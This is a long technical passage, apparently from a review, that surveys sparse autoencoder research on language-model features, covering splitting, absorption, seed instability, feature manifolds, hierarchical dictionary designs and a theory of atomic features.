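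The SAE with 1,536 latents, for example, has a latent for the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in the SAE with 768 latents have a similarity of only about 0.3 to it. When the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other inputs. The larger SAE's error rose only half as much. Adding all 657 of the larger SAE's novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

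Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the smaller SAE, so Leask and colleagues linked latents from the two SAEs whenever their similarity was above the threshold, then swapped each linked group as a whole. By adding the novel latents and then making these swaps, they could convert the smallest SAE into the next size up, and they repeated this until they reached 12,288 latents. The swaps usually reduced the number of active latents. Some groups showed ordinary splitting, with one latent in the smaller SAE and two in the larger. In others, one latent in the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller, as a latent for blue squares would resemble both a latent for blue and a latent for squares.

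The novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, but not how close the largest one was to complete. The first doubling reduced the squared error from 2.72 to 2.22, and the last reduced it from 1.21 to 1.14, so the gains became much smaller but didn't stop.

The threshold can also misclassify a latent as novel. A direction that is the sum of three perpendicular directions in equal amounts has a similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58, to each, so it would count as novel even if the smaller SAE already had all three. This can't be the usual case, because Leask and colleagues found that latents below the threshold tended to improve reconstruction when added, but low similarity alone doesn't prove that a particular latent is new.

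They concluded that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task. When they used single latents to detect known properties of a text, such as its language or the sentiment of a review, the effect of dictionary size varied between datasets.

### Splitting a latent into meta-latents

Leask and colleagues then looked for parts within the latents of a large GPT-2 SAE by training a meta-SAE on its 49,152 decoder directions. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, used about four of them for each direction, and explained 55.47% of the variance. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random directions for each latent would explain only about 5%, so the latents clearly have a great deal in common.

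According to *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, the six parts of the Einstein latent range in strength from 0.31 for science to 0.19 for words beginning with E. A rugby latent splits into sports, sports leagues, activities, Ireland and words beginning with R. An Android latent splits into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

Leask and colleagues tested whether a latent can be identified from its meta-latents. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick that latent's description from five options. It was right for 73% of a sample of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by chance. The test isn't demanding, because the four wrong options described random latents. "Science, famous people and Germany" would distinguish a latent for Einstein from latents for rugby and Android, even if it left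 out most of what is specific to Einstein. Distinguishing Einstein from Max Planck would be harder.

Meta-latents can also describe feature splitting. In an SAE with 24,576 latents, the latent for the word "talk" had a single meta-latent, for talking. In the SAE twice as large, this latent split into seven, most of which had the same meta-latent plus others. For example, the latent for "talk" as a noun also had meta-latents for verbs used as nouns and for conversations. But Bussmann and colleagues suspected that their method contributed to this pattern, because they had trained the meta-SAE on the latents of all eight SAEs together. Broad latents such as "talk" recur across several sizes, so training favors a meta-latent for each.

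An intervention gives some evidence that meta-latents matter to GPT-2's behaviour. When the researchers replaced the Tokyo latent with the Paris latent, the model's answers for Tokyo's country, language, continent and currency all changed to those of Paris. Exchanging only some of the meta-latents changed the language to French and the currency to the euro but kept Tokyo in Japan and Asia. The added meta-latent was for features of Romance languages, which fits the change of language. It is harder to explain why adding a meta-latent for words containing "-us" moved Tokyo to France while leaving it in Asia. The researchers found these edits by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, so it isn't surprising that some had an interesting effect.

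### From parts of latents to parts of features

These results are good evidence that many latents in large SAEs are not atomic, since a sum of a few other directions approximates each of them fairly well. Whether the network's own features have parts is a separate question.

Almost half the variance is unexplained. If the six Einstein meta-latents were perpendicular, they would account for 0.31² + 0.30² + 0.25² + 0.21² + 0.20² + 0.19² = 0.37 of the squared length of the Einstein direction, but they may overlap and account for more. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that "Einstein is greater than the sum of his meta-latents", and that the remainder could be unique to Einstein or have parts of its own.

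The remainder could be the network's real Einstein feature. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions for Einstein, Germany and physics, and an SAE has merged them into one latent because the other two are always active when Einstein is. If the latent contains all three in equal amounts, a meta-SAE with entries for Germany and physics would explain two thirds of it, and the missing third would be the direction for Einstein. The latent would then be composite even though the network's Einstein feature has no parts.

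The parts also depend on the size of the meta-SAE, and nothing about GPT-2 requires 2,304 meta-latents. A meta-SAE as large as the original SAE could learn the same latents again, so that each latent's only part would be itself. A commenter on the post argued that one could train a smaller meta-SAE even on an ideal set of features, because it could leave out rare properties with little added error. Another participant replied that ideal features would have no structure relating them, so there would be nothing for a meta-SAE to find. Both could be right, because a meta-SAE trained on unrelated directions would still return a decomposition, but with a very large error. The variance explained is therefore better evidence of structure than the plausible list of parts for the Einstein latent.

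Bussmann and colleagues don't claim to have found the true atoms, or that repeatedly training meta-SAEs on meta-SAEs would lead to them. They also raise the possibility that "part" is the wrong idea. In the containment model from philosophy, a complex concept literally has other concepts as parts. In the inferential model, it is related to them by the inferences people draw, such as from Einstein to physics. People can also infer from physics to Einstein, so latents would form a network with loops rather than a hierarchy. If the inferential model is right, there may be no lowest latents, even though each latent has only finitely many neighbours.

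### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

If SAEs were finding a network's base features, two SAEs of the same size should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only their random initial weights.

Paulo and Belrose compared two SAEs by pairing their latents to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both methods gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 30% of latents were shared in SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on part of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even when they compared one Pythia SAE with eight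 others, about 35% of its latents had no counterpart in any of them.

Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who trained only one SAE could therefore miss latents that another run would have found.

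Leask and colleagues had obtained a much higher figure when they compared GPT-2 SAEs of equal size, with 94% of latents having a similarity above 0.7 to some latent in the other SAE. Paulo and Belrose point out that such results came from smaller dictionaries and from SAEs that use the older penalty on latent values. They confirmed that SAEs with this penalty give more consistent latents than TopK SAEs. The design of the SAE thus partly determines how stable a network's "features" appear to be.

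Disagreement between seeds doesn't prove that a network has no unique set of features. SAE training can settle in many different local optima, and each might contain a different selection of the true features. But if all the latents came from one fixed set of features, larger dictionaries should overlap more, because each would contain more of that set. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less. Overlap increased when they trained the SAEs for longer, so insufficient training may be part of the reason.

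### Splitting a continuous feature

A continuous feature gives an SAE a further way to split latents. Suppose a feature can take any position on a circle of radius 1, as hue might. An SAE has N latents whose directions are evenly spaced around the circle, and for each input it activates only the nearest one, with value 1. Neighbouring directions are 2π/N apart in radians, so the worst case is a point halfway between two of them, at an angle of π/N from each. The distance from this point to the nearest direction is

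largest error = 2 sin(π/2N)

The error is 0.445 with N = 7 latents and 0.045 with N = 70. Using ten times as many latents cuts the error to about a tenth, but no finite number reduces it to zero.

Whether splitting ends therefore depends on whether the network uses the whole circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim concluded that the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B consists of seven separate states. If so, seven latents can represent the days without error, and splitting them further gains nothing. If the model also used the positions between the days, an SAE with one active latent at a time could keep splitting its latents indefinitely.

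An SAE that can activate two latents at once needs only four, pointing right, up, left and down, to represent every point on the circle exactly. But the sparsity penalty still favours more latents if it depends on the sum of their activations. This sum averages 1.27 with four directions. If an ideal encoder writes each point as a sum of its two nearest directions, the average falls to 1.05 with eight directions and 1.006 with 24. It approaches 1 but never reaches it, so adding directions always lowers the penalty a little.

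A feature manifold is a continuous shape, such as a circle or sphere, on which a feature's values lie. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on points from a circle. The loss kept falling gradually as the SAEs used dozens of latents, each covering a smaller arc. On some higher-dimensional spheres, SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off.

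Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general lower bound. Suppose a feature has d dimensions and values of length t, and an SAE uses one latent at a time to approximate it with an error of at most ε, choosing the latent's strength freely. The number of latents must then be at least

C(t/ε)ᵈ⁻¹

where C doesn't depend on t or ε. A tenfold reduction in error multiplies this bound by 10 for a circle and by 10,000 for a feature with five dimensions. They also prove that d perpendicular directions, which could represent the feature without any splitting, do not minimise the usual loss. Rotating a spare latent to point between them lowers it. They then argue, less formally, that the loss favours adding directions until the gaps between them are very small.

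If the commonest features are continuous, an SAE might spend most of its latents on them and miss rarer features. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature was continuous and all the others were simply present or absent. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. They also worked out a general condition for this problem. Suppose the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature is proportional to n^−β when n latents represent it. If β is smaller than α, the number of features found by an SAE with N latents grows only as

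N^((1+β)/(1+α))

Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. A rough estimate from how often latents fire in Gemma SAEs gives an α of 0.5 or more. With that β and an α of 0.5, the number of features found grows as the number of latents to the power 0.7, so an SAE with ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features.

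But the spheres were artificial, and all their points were the same distance from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues let this distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving after about 2d latents, enough for one in each direction along d perpendicular axes. They consider this variation more realistic because a real feature can be present to different degrees. The encoder's fixed threshold may explain the change, since a latent that covers a narrow arc for short activations covers a much wider one for long activations. Dalili and Mahdavi's result about the loss doesn't contradict this experiment, because it assumes activations of a fixed length and an encoder that finds the best latent values for every input.

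Evidence from real models is also inconclusive. If many latents tiled the same feature, their directions would be very close together. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In one SAE that had some, each one's nearest neighbour was a latent that never fired. An SAE trained on InceptionV1 had more close pairs, but these may simply have been duplicates.

Tiling is avoidable if each dictionary entry can have several dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi built SAEs whose entries are blocks of directions. They penalized the number of dimensions a block uses, but not the activation of all its directions together. On GPT-2, their design explained 98.8% of the variance, compared with 99.1% for a standard SAE trained on twice as much data. They prove that, for a single feature of fixed length, the best solution uses one block, provided the block has enough dimensions and the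 penalty is not too large. This block is unique except for its position in the dictionary and a rotation of the directions inside it. A circle would therefore have one entry, and no pair of axes for describing it would be more basic than any other.

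## Dictionaries trained to be hierarchical

An ordinary SAE doesn't indicate which specific latents belong under which general ones, so some researchers have built levels into the dictionary itself. Such a dictionary could show where a network's feature hierarchy ends, but only if its designer doesn't choose where the levels stop.

### Feature absorption

Researchers built levels into dictionaries mainly because of feature absorption, a fault that *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reported in ordinary SAEs. In feature absorption, a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of "is the word 'short'" in the taxonomic order, and a latent for the parent may stop firing on "short" when another latent covers that word.

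Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and "is the word 'short'" along (0, 1). The activation for "short" is (1, 1), and the activation for "sand" is (1, 0), ignoring its other features. An SAE with one latent for each direction activates both latents on "short", with values that add up to 2. But it could instead give the "short" latent the direction (0.71, 0.71), which reproduces (1, 1) on its own with a value of 1.41. The encoder then computes the S latent as the first coordinate minus the second, which gives 1 for "sand" and 0 for "short". Both versions reconstruct the two activations perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty.

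Unlike a merged latent for blue squares, absorption needs no extra entry, because the word "short" never occurs without its S.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When feature 1 occurred only alongside feature 0, the latent for feature 0 did not activate if feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed in the direction of the sum of the two features. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

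To look for it in a real model, they prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to read each letter from the activations. They compared the probes with Google DeepMind's released SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect an initial S, but it didn't fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter. After they removed the S component from its direction, switching it off made little difference.

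Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, so enlarging the dictionary does not fix it. They think their measure underestimates the problem, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the general latent fires weakly.

Absorption causes problems at both the top and the bottom of the taxonomy. The general latent comes to mean "starts with S, except for certain words", which nobody would choose as a level. The specific latent is at the bottom of the taxonomy, but it contains its parent as a component.

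### Parents and children at right angles

A theory of how models represent hierarchies would help in designing a better dictionary. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) derived one from the last step of a language model's computation. In that step, the model scores each word or word fragment in its vocabulary by taking the inner product of its final activation with a vector for that word or fragment. A higher score means a higher probability. They reasoned that adding a vector for "animal" to the activation should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of mammal words and bird words.

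For example, suppose the word "dog" has the vector (1, 1), "sparrow" has (1, −1), and every word that isn't an animal has (0, 0). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the scores of "dog" and "sparrow" by 1 each and leaves the rest alone, so (1, 0) can serve as the vector for animal. The vector for mammal is (1, 1), whose inner product is 2 with "dog" and 0 with the other words. Mammal minus animal is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to animal. Park and colleagues prove that this holds whenever such vectors exist:

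parent · (child − parent) = 0

In the example, animal and mammal are 45 degrees apart. Whatever the child adds to the parent is at a right angle to the parent. Mammal is then animal plus something else, so it is below animal in the taxonomic order and above it in the compositional order.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B with WordNet, a database that arranges English words under more and less general headings. They rescaled the vocabulary vectors so that they varied equally in every direction, then estimated a vector for each of 593 noun headings and 364 verb headings. For nouns, the theory predicts that words left out of the estimate will score 1 on their heading's vector and unrelated words will score 0, and the averages were close to this. Shuffling the vocabulary vectors destroyed the pattern. Results for Llama 3 8B were similar. But they used only headings with at least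 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which excludes the narrowest concepts, where a taxonomy would end.

Critics doubted that the right angles meant much. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, argues that they appear "practically everywhere", even among concepts that form no hierarchy. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Park replied that the right angles disappeared when he gave each child a random parent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that they would almost certainly disappear in this test. If a random parent r is perpendicular to mammal, then r · (mammal − r) is minus the squared length of r, which can't be zero, so r and mammal − r can't be perpendicular.

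Another of Park's controls used nonsense categories, such as dog, sandwich and running inside a larger set that added France, scientist and diamond. These also gave right angles, so sharing words between the parent and child categories is enough to produce them. But when he estimated parent and child from separate words, only the real categories kept their right angles.

This last result is the most convincing. The formula above is true exactly when parent · child equals the squared length of the parent, so the child contains the parent at full strength. Because the result was found with separate words, it suggests that the mammals in one sample share a component with the animals in another. The finding is limited to the vocabulary vectors, and *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method can't handle names split into several fragments,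 such as Babe Ruth under baseball player. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the hierarchical geometry to how often words appear near one another, and concludes that it need not involve exactly perpendicular directions.

### Nested reconstruction losses

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues proposed in 2025, take their name from Russian nesting dolls. The designer puts the dictionary in a fixed order and chooses several lengths, m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, the last of which is the whole dictionary. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, give the loss as

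L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖² + αA

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ latents alone, and αA is a term that helps to keep latents in use. The earliest latents must reconstruct every activation without help, which favours general features. Later ones can specialise.

The loss discourages absorption. Suppose the S latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in the second. If the S latent does not fire on "short", the first group reconstructs an activation of (1, 1) as (0, 0), a squared error of 2. If it fires, the first group returns (1, 0), an error of 1. The two groups together can reach zero error either way, so absorption raises the total error from 1 to 2. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of latent activation, absorption would reduce the penalty by only 0.06.

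The designer decides the number of groups, either by fixing the lengths before training or by drawing them at random for each batch. The last group is the lowest level only because the dictionary ends there. A latent's group also doesn't identify its parent, so researchers have to infer parent-child pairs afterwards from which latents fire together.

### Subtracting one direction at a time

Costa and colleagues instead changed the encoder. Their matching-pursuit SAE, or MP-SAE, finds the direction in the dictionary that has the largest inner product with the activation. It records that product as the latent's value, subtracts the value times the direction from the activation, and repeats on the remainder.

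Suppose the dictionary represents animal as (1, 0, 0), what dogs add to it as (0, 1, 0), and what wolves add as (0, 0.6, 0.8). A dog produces the activation (2, 1, 0). In the first round, the inner products are 2, 1 and 0.6, so the encoder picks animal and subtracts (2, 0, 0). In the second round, the inner products with the remainder, (0, 1, 0), are 0, 1 and 0.6, so the encoder picks dog, and the new remainder is zero. An encoder that used only the first round's inner products would need a threshold to keep the wolf latent inactive.

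Each step leaves a remainder perpendicular to the direction just picked, and the remainder's squared length falls by the square of the latent's value. In the example, the squared length goes from 5 to 1 to 0. More steps therefore never increase the error, which approaches zero if the directions span the whole space. The procedure has no natural end, so the designer must choose a stopping rule. In their synthetic experiment, Costa and colleagues stopped when the remainder was shorter than 0.05 or the set of active latents no longer changed. On a small language model, they trained with 100 active latents per activation.

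The encoder's steps also don't necessarily follow the levels of the hierarchy, because it picks the strongest direction first. If the activation were (1, 2, 0), it would pick dog before animal.

The synthetic experiment used 20 features in a two-level tree. Eleven were parents, and three of these had three children each. Costa and colleagues compared MP-SAE with a standard SAE, a Matryoshka SAE and a variant of TopK. When all the features were perpendicular, the standard SAE and the TopK variant showed absorption. The Matryoshka SAE sometimes avoided it, but gave children of the same parent directions that pointed partly away from one another. Perhaps its parent latents leaned towards the average of their children, and each child had to subtract its siblings' contribution to that average. MP-SAE recovered every feature exactly, both when all the features were perpendicular and when features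 with the same parent had a correlation of 0.3. It recovered them only partially at 0.6, and all the methods did badly at 0.9.

In this tree, parents and children were perpendicular by construction, which is the structure MP-SAE assumes. On activations from four image models, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than the other SAEs with the same number of active latents. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) compared SAE designs on GPT-2 Small. MP-SAE gave the best reconstruction but had more absorption and splitting than an ordinary TopK SAE, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right hierarchy.

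### Dictionaries with assigned parents

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane and colleagues (2025) present a hierarchical SAE with top-level features and low-level features beneath them, so the designers chose the number of levels. They report that when they trained it on Gemma-style vocabulary vectors without a rescaling like Park's, the features had no coherent meaning.

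In this comparison's breakdown of the word "Queen", two top-level features for "king" had values of about 0.53. The low-level features beneath them had values of about −0.001 and −0.005, so a dictionary's second level can contribute almost nothing even when the dictionary is designed to have one.

Tree SAE gives each latent below the top level a particular parent. The usual test of whether one latent is the parent of another is activation coverage, the share of the child's activations on which the parent is also active. Cao and colleagues found that this test accepts unrelated pairs. One latent fired on 20% of word fragments with no discernible meaning, so it covered many other latents. Another fired mainly on words for times, such as "today" and "morning", but also weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so it counted as the parent of a latent for political parties.

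They therefore added a reconstruction condition. They train a probe to detect when the child is active and treat its direction, d*, as the true direction of the child's concept. The score of a pair is

min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

where d_child and d_parent are the two decoder directions. The score is high only if both latents help to reconstruct the concept. This condition isn't sufficient alone. By direction, a latent for the prefixes "Mon" and "Poly" matched a Monday latent's concept better than its parent for times did, but "Monday" is not a kind of prefix.

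The design enforces coverage by setting a child to zero whenever its parent is inactive. To encourage the reconstruction condition, it uses a nested loss like that of a Matryoshka SAE. Cao and colleagues analyse one parent and one child with nearly perpendicular directions. Let p and c be the cosine similarities of the parent and the child to the child's true concept. Leaving out a small correction, the two losses are

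ordinary loss = 1 − p² − c²

nested loss = 2 − 2p² − c²

If the child contributes everything (p = 0, c = 1), the ordinary loss is 0, so minimizing it doesn't require the parent to be relevant. The nested loss is 1 in that case and falls to 0.5 if the two contribute equally. It would be lowest, at 0, if the parent came to represent the child's concept. A parent with several different children can't match them all, which presumably helps to keep it general.

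Training also moves children between parents. A parent's capacity is the total loss on the inputs where it is active, and children go one at a time to the parent with the most capacity per child. For example, if two parents have capacities of 12 and 5, the first gets three of four children and the second gets one. Only children that have stopped firing actually move. The data influence how many children a parent has, but the designer fixes the number of levels and the number of latents in each.

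Cao and colleagues trained all their SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents each. Tree SAEs reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. They had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and less than TopK SAEs. To test the hierarchy, the researchers sampled 100 parents from each SAE and counted the parent-child pairs in which both latents were among the five closest to the child's probe direction. Tree SAEs had substantially more such pairs than the other designs. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to divide the parent's cases rather than repeat one another. Some assigned pairs still failed the reconstruction condition, and the rigid structure left more latents unused than in other SAEs.

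### Whether more levels keep helping

None of these studies found a depth at which further division stops helping. Cao and colleagues compared dictionaries with two and four levels, and both did well on absorption and splitting. The four-level version became slightly less interpretable when they doubled the dictionary to about 49,000 latents, but one small decline doesn't establish a limit.

Their Matryoshka SAEs give some indirect evidence, because training determined how many latents were active at each level. With four levels and an average of 32 active latents, the first level supplied 20.7 and the next three supplied 4.7, 3.8 and 2.8. Deeper levels contributed fewer active latents even though the last level had seven times as many entries as the first, but the contribution had not reached zero by the last level.

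Costa and colleagues came closer to finding a turning point. On a language model trained on children's stories, they increased the number of latents that MP-SAE could use on each input and measured how varied the combinations of active latents were. The variety rose and then fell, and they interpret the fall as growing redundancy. But this peak concerns the number of latents per input, not the depth of a hierarchy, and the reconstruction error kept falling beyond the 100 latents used in training. On image models, the variety kept growing.

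Tree SAE has an explicit floor, because a latent can have children only if it fires at least once in every 50,000 word fragments. Cao and colleagues say they chose this threshold after observing that rarer features "should not be decomposed further". They trained on 500 million fragments, so a latent at the threshold would fire about 10,000 times, and its children would have to share those examples. The floor may therefore reflect how much data an SAE needs to learn a distinction, rather than a limit on the distinctions GPT-2 makes.

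## The atomic theory of features and its tests

The designer of a Tree SAE or a Matryoshka SAE chooses its levels. Peng and colleagues argue that designers may not need to build in levels. If a model's representations consist of a fixed set of atomic features, an ordinary SAE should find more of these features, both general and specific, as its dictionary grows, and should keep the ones that smaller SAEs found. This is the strongest current case for atomic features because it includes theorems about when such features are unique and predictions that experiments could have contradicted.

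### What the theory assumes

The theory starts from the equation f(x) = Az(x), which writes a model's vector as a weighted sum of feature directions. The vector has d dimensions, and there are M features, each with a direction of length 1. No input has more than K features present, and their strengths are never negative. The features must also be recoverable from the vector, which Peng and colleagues express as

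‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ between 0 and 1 and every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries. The limit is 2K because v stands for the difference between two possible descriptions, each with up to K entries. If two descriptions differ, their vectors must differ by at least γ times as much.

The pentagon of five features in two dimensions meets this condition for K = 1, with γ as high as 0.44. It fails for K = 2, because two features that aren't neighbours can produce the same vector as the feature between them. For a given K and γ, random directions are very likely to meet the condition if d is large enough, and d needs to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of M.

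The condition guarantees that some method can recover the features, but not that an SAE's encoder can, because the encoder takes only one linear measurement per latent and applies a threshold. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the same three researchers found that nonlinear methods have an advantage over linear ones, but that even with linear methods the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

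All of this is a postulate, and Peng and colleagues don't claim to prove that any model satisfies it. They note that someone could take the strength of its consequences as evidence against the postulate.

### Uniqueness among efficient dictionaries

Suppose a rival dictionary also reproduces every f(x) exactly, using m directions with at most k active at once. Peng and colleagues call it efficient if at least one of these holds:

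- m = M and k = K
- k < K
- m < M and k < 2K

They prove (Theorem 1) that if the features vary richly enough, the atomic dictionary is the only efficient one, apart from the order of its entries. So no exact dictionary of any size has a smaller maximum number of active entries than the atomic one. A dictionary with fewer than M entries must use at least 2K of them on some input.

The hardest part of the proof is ruling out smaller dictionaries. Peng and colleagues link each atom to the rival directions that combine to form it. They show that if k is less than 2K, every group of atoms is linked to at least as many rival directions as it has atoms. By Hall's marriage theorem, each atom can then be paired with a different rival direction, so the rival dictionary has at least M entries. They used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and have released proofs that the program Lean can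 check.

A smaller dictionary may still split the theory's "atomic" features into parts if it uses enough entries at once. The meta-SAE of Leask and colleagues, for example, approximates each latent with about four entries from a much smaller list. Theorem 1 doesn't exclude an exact decomposition of this kind, because its descriptions are more than twice as long as those using the atoms. In Bushnaq's example of 1,000 animals and 50 attributes, the animals would be the atoms if texts mentioned only a few at a time. The attributes make a smaller dictionary, but describing one animal can require all 50 of them. The theory is thus closer to the test of shortest description than to a test of whether a feature has parts.

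Peng and colleagues also prove that for almost every choice of directions, a smaller dictionary has to use many more entries than 2K. If m is greater than d, the minimum is

k ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(M − m)/M

With 3,072 dimensions, omitting a tenth of the entries would require at least 309 active entries on some input. But "almost every" excludes directions with special relations to one another. The GPT-2 latents seem to have such relations, because a few meta-latents explain far more of their variance than random directions would.

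### A check on the richness condition

The earlier network with three colours and three shapes seems to contradict Theorem 1. Its six directions describe every picture with two active entries, but the nine-entry dictionary of combinations describes every picture just as exactly with one active entry. Since 1 is less than K = 2, the nine-entry dictionary is efficient, but it isn't the atomic dictionary.

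This network doesn't contradict the theorem, because its activations aren't rich. Each input that activates only a given group of K atoms defines a point whose coordinates are the K activation strengths. The activations are K-rich if, for every group of K atoms, no finite set of smaller subspaces together contains all these points. When K = 2, the points lie in a plane and the smaller subspaces are lines through zero.

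If blue and square are each either absent or present with strength 1, every blue square gives the point (1, 1), and a single latent along the line through the origin and that point can reproduce it. One latent is still enough if the two strengths change together. For example, (0.5, 0.5) and (2, 2) are on the same line, so the same latent can reproduce them by taking different values.

Suppose each strength can instead be 1, 2 or 3, regardless of the other. The nine possible points for a blue square lie on seven lines, because (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) share one. A dictionary with 7 × 9 = 63 latents could still describe every picture exactly with one active latent. A finite list of lines is insufficient only when the strengths vary continuously and independently. In that case, the blue-square latent's closest approximation to a picture with blue at 2 and square at 1 is (1.5, 1.5), a squared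 error of 0.5, while the six original directions still reproduce the picture exactly.

Theorem 1 therefore depends on features having graded strengths that vary separately. This is plausible for topics, since a text can be mostly about tennis and slightly about England. It is less plausible for a feature such as whether a word begins with S.

Richness also has to hold for every group of K atoms, even groups that never occur together. In the example of colours and shapes, there would have to be pictures that were both blue and red and had no shape. The example needs less than this. If strengths vary freely within each of the nine real combinations, the planes for blue squares and blue circles share only the blue direction, so any rival dictionary with six entries and two active at once must contain that direction. But the general theorem assumes full richness, so if K were 32, there would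 have to be texts about every possible combination of 32 features.

### What a small dictionary should find

Theorem 2 drops the demand for every combination and comes closer to how researchers use SAEs. It concerns dictionaries with too few entries for all the atoms, which reproduce the vectors only approximately and reflect a particular collection of data. They must still use at most K entries at once, and their error must be within a constant factor of the best possible. Under these conditions, a dictionary with m entries approximately recovers atom i, both its direction and the inputs it is active on, if

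pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs that contain atom i, and T(m) is the sum of pᵢ over all atoms except the m most common. Peng and colleagues call this the recovery principle. As a dictionary grows, it recovers atoms in order of frequency, starting with the most common, and T(m) falls.

The theorem requires that whenever one atom is present, every other atom has at least some minimum chance of being absent. Without this condition, the data could not distinguish two atoms that always occurred together. The strengths must also vary over their full range within each combination that occurs, so all-or-nothing features are excluded here too.

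Peng and colleagues explain the idea with an invented word. Suppose you look out of your window every day and see a tree by a sidewalk. If you wanted a very small vocabulary, you might coin "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, you would have to add a word such as "nosidewalk" and use both. Your vocabulary would then have two words, as many as with "tree" and "sidewalk", and you would need two words to describe a tree when one would have been enough.

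This argument works best if we measure the longest description rather than the average one. If 95% of your views include both a tree and a sidewalk and 5% include only the tree, describing them with "tree" and "sidewalk" takes 1.95 words on average, while the invented pair takes only 1.05. An SAE with a penalty on the average number of active latents could therefore learn the invented pair instead. Peng and colleagues used TopK SAEs, which apply the same limit to every input and don't reward descriptions that stay below it.

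The guarantee in Theorem 2 is also weak. If the frequency of the ith most common atom is proportional to i^−α, with α above 1, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows as m^(1−1/α). With α = 2, a dictionary 32 times as large is guaranteed to recover only about 5.7 times as many. Moreover, with K = 8 and γ = 0.5, the steps of the proof give a constant C larger than 10²⁰⁰, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing until the dictionary has room for practically every atom.

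Simulations give better support for recovery at realistic sizes. Peng and colleagues generated 512-dimensional vectors from 4,096 atoms, eight active at a time, and trained TopK SAEs with up to 4,096 latents on them. The SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees. In one setting with the correct number of active latents, about 94% to 96% of a smaller SAE's latents had a counterpart with similar activations in every larger SAE.

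### Parents, children and molecules

Theorem 2 doesn't cover a parent feature that is present whenever its child is. Theorem 3 extends it to families of one parent and two children, in which exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. For sufficiently common families, a good dictionary has a separate latent for each of the three features, and each latent activates on nearly the same inputs as its feature.

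The directions are less certain. Suppose an input contains parent P with strength 3 and child C with strength 2. Its vector can be written in two ways:

3P + 2C = 5P + 2(C − P)

The same latents would be active on the same inputs whether the child's direction is C or C − P. The theory therefore determines the features' positions in a taxonomy better than it determines how they are composed.

The formula also shows how the theorem avoids feature absorption. In absorption, the child's latent takes over the parent's contribution:

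3P + 2C = 1P + 2(C + P)

Here the parent's latent falls from 3 to 1. If the parent had strength 1 and the child 2, the latent would have to fall to −1, but an SAE's latents can't be negative. Peng and colleagues assume that a child can be stronger than its parent. In the earlier example of the word "short", parent and child both had strength 1, so absorption was exact. So whether absorption disappears in larger dictionaries may depend on how the strengths of real features vary.

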